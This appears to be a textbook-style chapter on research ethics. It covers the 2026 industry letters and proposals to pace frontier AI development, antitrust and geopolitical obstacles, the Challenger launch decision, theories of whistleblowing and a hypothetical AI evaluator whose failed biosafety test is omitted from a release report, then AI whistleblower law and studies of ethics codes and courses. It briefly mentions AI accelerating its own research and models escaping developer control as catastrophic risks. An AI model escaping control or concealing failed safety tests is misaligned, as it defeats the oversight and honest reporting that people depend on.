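On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed the public letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count later passed 1,200. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

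The letter asks only for the ability to slow research down. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could therefore sign it even if they thought it too early to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that some signatories had serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

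Earlier petitions had asked for much more than the 2026 letter. An open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the companies carried on. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for the time being, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes as a moratorium. The 2026 letter's signatories included people who could slow the work down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge matters a lot in a stag hunt, because each player has to know that the others would like to slow down too.

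### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation became public, Amodei proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the break-in at Hugging Face could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but not to halt training. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

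His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals didn't. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with the government's help. Third, democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators come first because they would check compliance with the later steps.

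Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators as well. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not reduce dangers inside the companies. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace. Meta was not among them, although its chief scientist had signed the employees' letter in July. If the four expect another large developer to keep racing, they have less reason to trust any agreement.

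Employees of rival companies were also organising. The Irish Times describes encrypted chats and private dinners where they discussed what to do, and some urged their executives to pause. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff set out to help workers jointly hold their companies to their safety commitments. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. If he meant it, his position was that of a player in a stag hunt, who will cooperate if the others do.

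### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a simple agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever the reason, and a promise to develop models more slowly could count as one. For other agreements, judges weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. One precedent is the 1978 case that the National Society of Professional Engineers lost over its ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, but the Supreme Court refused to accept this as a reason for suppressing competition.

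*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI products sued the companies six days after Amodei's essay. They claim that the executives' public replies helped form an illegal agreement, and they also cite the employees' July letter. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The suit may fail, but it gives every executive a reason not to say what she would do if the others slowed down, even though the others need to know this.

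Amodei wants the government to mediate these discussions or at least permit them. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators, regulators and smaller companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement. Companies can also fund safety research together while each sets its own schedule, which Holland & Knight considers much easier to defend.

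### Washington, Beijing and the position in December

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is a modest step but could be useful, because two countries that can't tell each other about an accident are unlikely to let each other inspect their data centres.

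The response from China was hostile. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The Chinese have some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants to negotiate with them on safety while continuing to restrict their access to advanced chips. He may be right about the chips, but he can't expect China to trust him quickly while he is also trying to weaken it as a competitor.

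On 30 November several companies tried again. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can improve itself, and control the pace of the most capable models. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. UA.News reports that Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would keep each new model out of research on increasing capabilities for its first 14 days. Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, so it will lose less than six weeks of progress.

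On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards. OpenAI proposed tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could supply the boundary that AI lacks, but OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that companies calculate it differently. OpenAI also didn't explain who would enforce the limits.

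Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. But *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. By early December the companies had publicly agreed that they should slow down, but nothing obliged them to.

### The case against slowing down

A slowdown delays the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The delay in benefits is a good argument against a long halt with no plan for using the time. It is a weaker argument against a short halt, because doctors and scientists would keep the models they already have, and nobody has yet made full use of those.

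Critics who suspect the companies' motives say a slowdown protects whoever is ahead. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation and small ones can't. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $10 million. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) adds that Anthropic's voluntary limits become an advantage once the state imposes them on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also objects to the evaluators. It claims that METR's funding connects it to Anthropic and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

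The danger may still be real, since a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. But the chance of profit is a good reason not to let companies write the rule or choose and pay their own inspectors. A law could also exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier, although safety advocates worry about small models too, because anyone can download and alter them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. The biologists at Asilomar faced the same complaint about policing themselves, with far less money at stake.

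The hardest objection to answer is that some rivals won't stop. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. A follower that close, if it kept up its pace, would catch up in four months if the leaders stopped, or eight if they continued at half speed. (Followers learn from the leaders, so they might slow down somewhat too.) Both are less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. An American law could bind Meta, but not a Chinese company in the same position. A slowdown among a few American companies can therefore provide some months for urgent safety work, but a longer one would require China to take part.

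Others think the proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example, and that the example is still woefully inadequate. Amodei had already argued that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

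### What one researcher can do

A single researcher can't impose a slowdown, but she can make it easier for others to agree to one. She can start by saying that she would support it. If she is afraid to speak out alone, she can sign a conditional petition, which the organisers publish only if, say, 500 colleagues also sign. If too few do, nobody learns her name. This solves the stag hunt on a small scale, because nobody has to move first.

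She also has some influence when she changes jobs. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He is describing his own firm's success, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. But the candidate only has to write one honest email, and a company losing good applicants has a selfish reason to read it.

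Her technical skills may matter more. Companies can't keep to a limit they can't measure, so she could work on a way to calculate perplexity that gives comparable results across companies, or a way to confirm how much computing power went into a training run without revealing the model. This work is useful in both of the games above, even if politicians take years to act.

She can also help define the boundary, as Berg and Adamala did for experiments they had planned themselves. If she knows which experiment in her field worries her most, she can describe it precisely and say publicly what evidence would persuade her that it was safe. Other people will take her more seriously if she has something to lose by stopping. She should not try to arrange a joint schedule with a friend at a rival company, though, because antitrust lawyers look for that kind of agreement. She can take the proposal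 to a legislator, a regulator or a professional society, and should insist that people outside the field help set the agenda.

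## Objecting, refusing and reporting a danger

Most engineers and scientists who notice a danger can't stop a project themselves. They have to tell someone who can, and sometimes that person disagrees and carries on. The engineer then has to decide whether she has done enough. If she hasn't, her next step may be whistleblowing, which means disclosing a danger or wrong at her organisation to someone outside the normal chain of command who can act on it.

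### The night before Challenger's launch

The Morton Thiokol engineers who advised against launching Challenger in January 1986 had good evidence, a unanimous recommendation and the support of Robert Lund, their vice-president for engineering. Testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* shows how they still lost the argument.

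Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's boosters. At ignition, pressure pushed the joint slightly open, so the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the boosters from the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left black soot. Boisjoly said that sealing a joint with cold rubber was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

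On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. A later forecast gave about 26°F for the planned launch time the next morning. They called NASA at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, one of the managers listening, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, but another, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions. Reinartz discussed Thiokol's concerns with his director at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, but decided not to take them to the managers of the whole shuttle programme.

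In a second call that evening, Lund recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA's George Hardy said he was "appalled", but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that they wouldn't be able to launch until April. NASA reasonably countered that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Someone asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern. He couldn't, because he didn't have the data on how well cold rings spring back, which he had been trying to get since October.

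Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. They cited tests in which a ring still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. But the engineers feared that a cold ring would move too slowly, which a test of a damaged ring doesn't settle. Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Lund's boss then asked him to put on his management hat, and Thiokol recommended launching.

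Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly. That night it tried to prove that the rings would fail, and it couldn't. "I should have detected that," he told the Commission. Anyone who raises a warning can learn from his mistake by asking early in the meeting which side has to prove its case.

### How damage came to seem normal

NASA had known about the joints for years. In 1982 it listed them as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 it imposed a formal restriction on launches because of the O-rings, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the restriction nor the waivers. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

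The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained this as the normalization of deviance in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. When the rings first came back damaged, which the design hadn't predicted, engineers studied the damage, found that some margin remained, and classed it as acceptable. Because the next flight succeeded, they came to expect this damage. When slightly worse damage appeared, they compared it with this new normal instead of the original design. Vaughan thinks that people at NASA and Thiokol mostly followed their rules, and that these rules gave little weight to an experienced engineer's unease if he had no numbers to support it.

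Her account is a better explanation than recklessness for why capable people kept flying with a faulty joint. Boisjoly himself had accepted flights within the range of past experience. But normalization explains the final decision less well, because 26°F was far outside that range. Nobody had shown that the launch was safe, even by the relaxed standards NASA and Thiokol had come to accept.

Some critics think the engineers could have won the argument with a better chart. The statistician Edward Tufte, in *Visual Explanations* (1997), complained that Thiokol's charts left out the flights without damage. If one looks only at the damaged flights, they are spread between 53°F and 75°F, and temperature seems not to matter. The Commission compared all the flights and found damage on three of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance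 that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be only about 1 in 300. (This slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.)

Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that the engineers didn't have the ring temperatures for all those flights that night, and that Tufte's own chart mixed different kinds of damage and different kinds of temperature. This is a good defence of people who had a few hours to prepare, but Tufte's general point is still useful to anyone with more time. A warning should include the cases where nothing went wrong, because otherwise the listener can't tell whether the suspected cause matters.

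### What happened to Boisjoly

After the accident, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission that the teleconference had taken place. Boisjoly testified and handed over his memos. In one, from July 1985, he had warned Lund that a failed joint could kill people. In an account on the Online Ethics Center's website, Boisjoly writes that all the engineers who spoke out against the launch had kept to the chain of command, and that they were later punished to varying degrees for testifying.

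Thiokol kept Boisjoly away from NASA and from the redesign of the joint, and some colleagues and neighbours shunned him. He went on sick leave within months and never returned to the company. He sued Thiokol and lost. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its Prize for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility. He lectured on ethics for much of the rest of his life and died in 2012.

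Ethics Alarms' *Ethics Hero Emeritus Roger Boisjoly 1938 2012* (2012) claims that Thiokol and NASA effectively blackballed both Boisjoly and McDonald, but this is wrong about McDonald. Thiokol demoted him, members of Congress protested, and the company then put him in charge of redesigning the joint. The two men had given similar testimony, so the difference in how they were treated probably had a lot to do with who was willing to defend them.

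### What to do after being overruled

Boisjoly told the Commission that managers have a right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide, so he saw no point in doing more. He had reason to be discouraged, but about eleven hours remained before the launch, and the shuttle programme's senior managers, who could have stopped it, hadn't heard the objection. An engineer in his position has more options than he used. They are listed below, roughly from least to most drastic, and how many of them an engineer has time for depends on how soon the harm could happen.

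An engineer or scientist who objects to a decision should begin by writing down what could fail, what evidence she has, what she recommends, and who decided otherwise and why. This takes about an hour and often exposes gaps in her own argument. It also makes it harder for anyone to claim later that they weren't warned. But she may mistakenly treat the memo as the end of her duty. She should keep the memo on the company's systems, because taking confidential files home could get her fired or sued even if she is right about the danger. If people could die within the hour, she should tell someone before she writes anything.

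She then takes the warning to someone with the power to stop the work, and checks that they received it. It helps to say "I recommend that we don't launch below 53°F" instead of "I'm concerned about the cold", since Reinartz and Lovingood disagreed about what they had heard. She should ask for a written answer by a certain date. Going over her manager's head may damage their relationship, and senior people may ignore her, as Google's leaders ignored Alex Turner's emails. But she should skip her manager if he is hiding the problem or there's no time to wait for him.

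If time allows, she should ask a competent person with no stake in the project whether she is right. LeMessurier did this before the Citicorp repair. A friend who shares her worries is a poor choice, because she needs someone willing to tell her she's mistaken. Confidentiality can make this difficult, though she can often describe the technical problem without naming the client. She can skip this step if the evidence is plain, such as a visibly bending beam.

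An engineer can also refuse to sign. McDonald refused to sign the approval for Challenger's launch, so Joseph Kilminster, another Thiokol manager, signed instead. The launch went ahead, but someone else had to take responsibility for it. Refusing can stop the work where the law requires a particular person's seal. In other cases it may only remove the most careful person from the decision. An engineer should always refuse if signing would mean certifying something she believes is false, and NSPE's rules also forbid engineers to seal unsafe plans.

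Formal channels include an ethics office, an anonymous hotline and the board of directors. They can get an engineer's warning past a hostile manager and create a record that helps her if the company retaliates. But an anonymous report won't reliably hide her identity when only four people knew about the test it describes, and the people who run the channel work for the company. If she has good reason to expect them to destroy evidence, she should go directly to a regulator.

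Unlike a journalist, a regulator can demand documents and interviews and sometimes halt the work. Reporting to a regulator also exposes fewer secrets and usually has more legal protection than talking to the press. But regulators can be slow, and some lack the expertise or legal power to act. An engineer who knows that a bridge may collapse this week should call the authority that can close it, even if she hasn't yet tried the company's hotline.

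Going public is justified when the people in danger need to know and nobody else will protect them. It's also the hardest step to undo. If a scientist or engineer is wrong, she may cause a panic or ruin an innocent person's reputation. If she reveals too much, she may help someone cause the harm, though she can often reduce that risk by describing the danger without the technical details.

A scientist or engineer can resign before she has tried everything else. Resigning ends her own part in the work and sometimes draws attention, as Jacob Coxon's resignation did. But she loses access to information and any influence over the decision. If she resigns without telling anyone about the danger, the people exposed to it are no safer. In most cases she should report the danger while she still has access to the evidence, and then decide whether she can stay.

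### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

Whether someone must take the later steps depends partly on the harm they risk by doing so, and the best data differ on that risk. For *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (2008), A. J. Brown and colleagues surveyed 7,663 public servants in 118 agencies. About 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly for it. In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed about 42,000 American federal employees. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed that others had identified them as the source said they had suffered reprisals or threats.

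The figures are much worse for people who expose large corporate frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing significant responsibilities.

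These figures differ mainly because they describe different people. Most of the Australian public servants had reported something internally, often something minor, while the fraud cases were serious enough to become public and involved people whose names were known. The two surveys of public employees probably understate retaliation, because they missed anyone who had already left over it. All three sets of figures rely largely on the whistleblowers' own accounts, and none covers AI companies. Someone at an AI company could reasonably expect to get through an internal report but to suffer badly for a public accusation under her own name.

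### When whistleblowing is permitted and when it is required

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions in the early 1980s, partly in response to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his view, an employee may go public if three conditions hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
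2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the internal procedures, going up to the board if necessary.

She is *required* to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the danger.
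5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

On the night before Challenger's launch, Boisjoly met the first two conditions. He arguably didn't meet the third, because he could still have tried the shuttle programme's senior managers, and it is doubtful that he met the fourth, because he had photographs but no numbers. By De George's standard, he had no duty to call a newspaper that night. That seems right, though a duty to make one more phone call within NASA would have been much less demanding.

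Michael Davis raised three objections to this kind of theory in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). First, the theory treats the whistleblower as a bystander who must prevent harm when she can do so with only a modest sacrifice. But whistleblowers often lose their careers, so the theory should hardly ever require whistleblowing. Second, many whistleblowers reveal wrongs that are already over, so they have no harm to prevent. Third, whistleblowers seldom succeed in preventing harm, so few could satisfy the fifth condition.

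Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. He argues that an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, believes the organisation is doing serious moral wrong, and believes her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. On this view, the whistleblower is a participant who has to stop making things worse, so people can reasonably expect her to sacrifice more than a bystander who helps strangers.

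Davis tests his theory on Boisjoly's testimony after the accident. De George's conditions do not easily explain why Boisjoly had to testify, because the seven astronauts were already dead. On Davis's theory, if Boisjoly had stayed silent while Thiokol gave an incomplete account of the launch decision, the company would have been using his work and good name to mislead the public.

Davis's theory also has gaps. An accountant who learns that her company's bridge is about to collapse has contributed almost nothing to the danger, so under the theory she has little or no duty to warn anyone, although she plainly ought to. The theory also doesn't cover honest mistakes that can kill people but aren't serious moral wrongs. De George's theory deals better with both cases. The two theories are most useful together, since a person can have a duty because people are in danger, because she is taking part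 in a wrong, or for both reasons.

### An evaluator and a missing test

Suppose an evaluator at a frontier AI company tests a new model before its release. The company's limit is that the model may give useful help with making a dangerous pathogen in at most 1 of 50 attempts. In her test, it does so in 6 of 50. If the true rate were at the limit, she would see six or more successes in only about one in 2,000 such tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The company releases the model and publishes a report saying that it passed its biological safety tests. The report describes nine tests, all of which the model passed, and omits hers.

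There may be an innocent explanation, such as a fault in the test or a retrained model that a colleague has since tested. She should ask her manager and look at the results of any new test. A company can have a good reason not to publish the questions, because they could help someone make a pathogen. But that doesn't justify hiding the result, since the company could report that the model failed one test and leave out the details.

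If the company has no good explanation and refuses to correct the report, De George would first ask whether the model will do serious harm. That is unclear, because a model that helps in 6 of 50 attempts may or may not enable a novice to make a weapon. Her records would easily convince an impartial observer that the report is misleading, but De George's fourth condition requires proof of the danger itself. His fifth condition is easier to satisfy than usual, because the company could correct the report in a day. If she has exhausted the internal channels and has good grounds for thinking the danger is serious, De George would probably permit her to go public. Whether he would require it depends on evidence she may not have.

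Under Davis's theory, the evaluator has a duty to disclose the omission even if she can't prove that the model will hurt anyone. She learned of the result through a job she took voluntarily, and the company is deceiving people about a danger that could affect them. Readers trust the report partly because the company employs evaluators like her, so her work supports the deception as long as she stays silent. Davis's answer is more convincing here because we know the company is deceiving people but can only speculate about the harm.

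The case is less clear if she works for an outside organisation that the company hired. She isn't a member of the company that is doing wrong, so Davis's conditions don't fit exactly, although her own organisation's name may appear in the report. In either case, she can limit the disclosure by telling an authority that the company left out a failed test and withholding the questions and the model's answers from everyone else.

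### Why AI is hard for whistleblower law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. These laws work well for bridges, because an engineer who reports that a girder is too weak can point to the building code it violates. But an AI model can be dangerous without breaking any rule, because legislators have written few rules about what models may do.

The evidence is also likely to be confidential. Test results, model weights and internal messages may all be trade secrets. A 2016 American law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't protect someone who reports a company for doing something dangerous but legal.

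Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. The law would have given him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

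In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

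It can also be very hard to tell whether a company has retaliated. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the accusation. As Sayidali and her co-authors note, outsiders can hardly establish the real reason for the dismissal, and her former colleagues may become more cautious either way.

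### What the law protects now

California was the first American state to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. Its law, SB 53, was signed in September 2025 and applies to companies that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law has two levels of protection. It protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. It protects reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only when they come from "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Nobody yet knows whether courts will read that definition as a few members of a safety team or as a large share of the staff.

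The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also very high. The danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must involve one of a few listed causes, such as a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. An employee who expects a model to hurt 40 people would instead have to find a law that the company had broken.

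The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel for reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that the company must also send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries to its directors. This would have been useful at NASA, where the people at the top didn't know what the engineers had said. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of $500 million, the yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". A lawsuit by the employee is a stronger deterrent, because the company may have to prove that it would have treated her the same way without her report.

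California's SB 53 gives no whistleblower protection to contractors or outside evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. "Illusion" is a fair description for evaluators at other organisations, but it is too strong for the law as a whole, which lets any employee report a misleading safety statement.

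The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. From August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. They can report internally or go directly to an authority. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has run an encrypted channel for such reports since November 2025. The directive also protects some people who go public, for instance if an authority has not acted within three months (six in some cases) or if the danger is imminent. But the report must still concern a breach of the rules, or at least conduct that defeats their purpose. Someone who works in California can report to the AI Office, but European law probably won't protect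 her from being fired.

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), he tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. The bill would protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the danger itself broke no law. According to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, employees could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

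| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Pending in November 2026 |
| Who is covered | Employees; only some of them for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors, applicants, former staff and others | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of law, and catastrophic risks above the threshold | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to specific dangers |
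| To whom | The company, the state attorney general or a federal authority | The company or an authority, and the public in some cases | The company, federal authorities or Congress |

California's protections may not last in their present form. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety laws for the most capable models with federal rules. If SB 53's duties disappeared, employees could no longer rely on violations of them when reporting a company, unless the federal rules were equally broad.

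If the evaluator with the missing test is an employee in California, she can tell the attorney general about the misleading safety report without proving that the model could kill more than 50 people. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The company could answer that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under SB 53, so her written question to her manager and his reply would be important evidence. SB 53 wouldn't protect her if she went to a newspaper first.

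If she works for an outside evaluator, she should check her contract and the law where she lives before she takes the job. If the AI company has sold shares to the public, federal securities law might help, because it can protect a contractor's employees who report that a company has misled investors. But this depends on whether the missing test would matter to investors, and a court might not decide that for years. Her employer could protect her better by accepting work only if it has the right to publish a correction whenever a client misreports its results.

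## Whether codes, courses, reviews and licences change conduct

Whistleblowing is a last resort, and an organisation that wants fewer people to need it has to influence decisions earlier. It can adopt a code of ethics, teach ethics, review projects before they go ahead, or require licences. These measures take time or money, which is wasted if they change only what people know or write down. Researchers can rarely watch people decide whether to hide a defect, so most studies ask people what they would do, or compare what they wrote before and after one of these measures.

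### Showing people a code

A code can tell people about a duty they didn't know they had, such as reporting a risk. It can also help someone who already knows her duty, because she can cite the code when she refuses an instruction, and her profession can punish colleagues who ignore it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) mainly tested whether reading a code changes how people answer ethical questions.

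Researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half of each group, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture was based on the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others were told only that it was based on strong ethical standards. For each of 11 situations, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any answer among either the students or the developers.

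In one situation, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions fraud, participants had to say whether they would write software that behaved differently when it detected a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics (43%) said they would, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't (38%). Yet 100 of these 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

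The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. The results are compatible with the code reducing the share willing to cheat by 13 percentage points or raising it by 24. If the code changed one professional's mind in ten, a study of this size would probably miss it. The difference between what the two groups were told was also small, because the control group had heard about the company's strong ethical standards too.

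The experiment also didn't test a code backed by sanctions, since nobody could lose a job or a licence over an answer. Only 39 of the 105 professionals had known that ACM had a code. McNamara and colleagues review studies in other fields, several of which found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no effect. The evidence doesn't show that codes are useless, but it gives an employer little reason to expect much from emailing one to its staff.

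A news story may work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had been willing to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. The students weren't assigned to these groups at random, and those who follow such news may be more conscientious anyway. An employer could test the idea by teaching a few real cases to a random half of its new staff. However, some of Volkswagen's own engineers recognized the problem and objected to their managers without going to the authorities.

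### Courses and the culture around them

Ethics courses are supposed to help students notice moral problems, reason about them, and care enough to act. The sociologist Erin Cech studied the last of these in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014). She followed 326 engineering students at four Massachusetts colleges, more than half of them at MIT, from their first year until 18 months after graduation. She asked them how much a successful career depended on professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. She also asked how much they personally valued social aims such as improving society and helping others in need.

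The students came to care less about public welfare. Their average score for the social aims fell from 2.94 in the first year to 2.74 in the fourth, a small drop but larger than chance would likely produce. According to a university's summary of the study, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, interest did not recover among those who took engineering jobs.

Cech blames a culture in which people regard public welfare as marginal to "real" engineering. They think politics has no place in technical work, social skills matter less than technical ones, and people succeed or fail on merit alone. She told NSPE's magazine that programmes often confine social issues to a separate ethics class. If she is right, adding another could reinforce the idea that ethics is not part of an engineer's job.

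Students who thought their programme emphasized ethical and social issues cared more later. Each extra point in their rating of that emphasis went with later scores about 0.26 to 0.35 points higher on the four measures. This gives some reason to change the technical courses as well, but students who already cared may have noticed such teaching more. Cech also followed only engineering students, so her study can't show that engineering courses caused the decline, since students of other subjects, such as history, might also lose some of their idealism by the age of 22.

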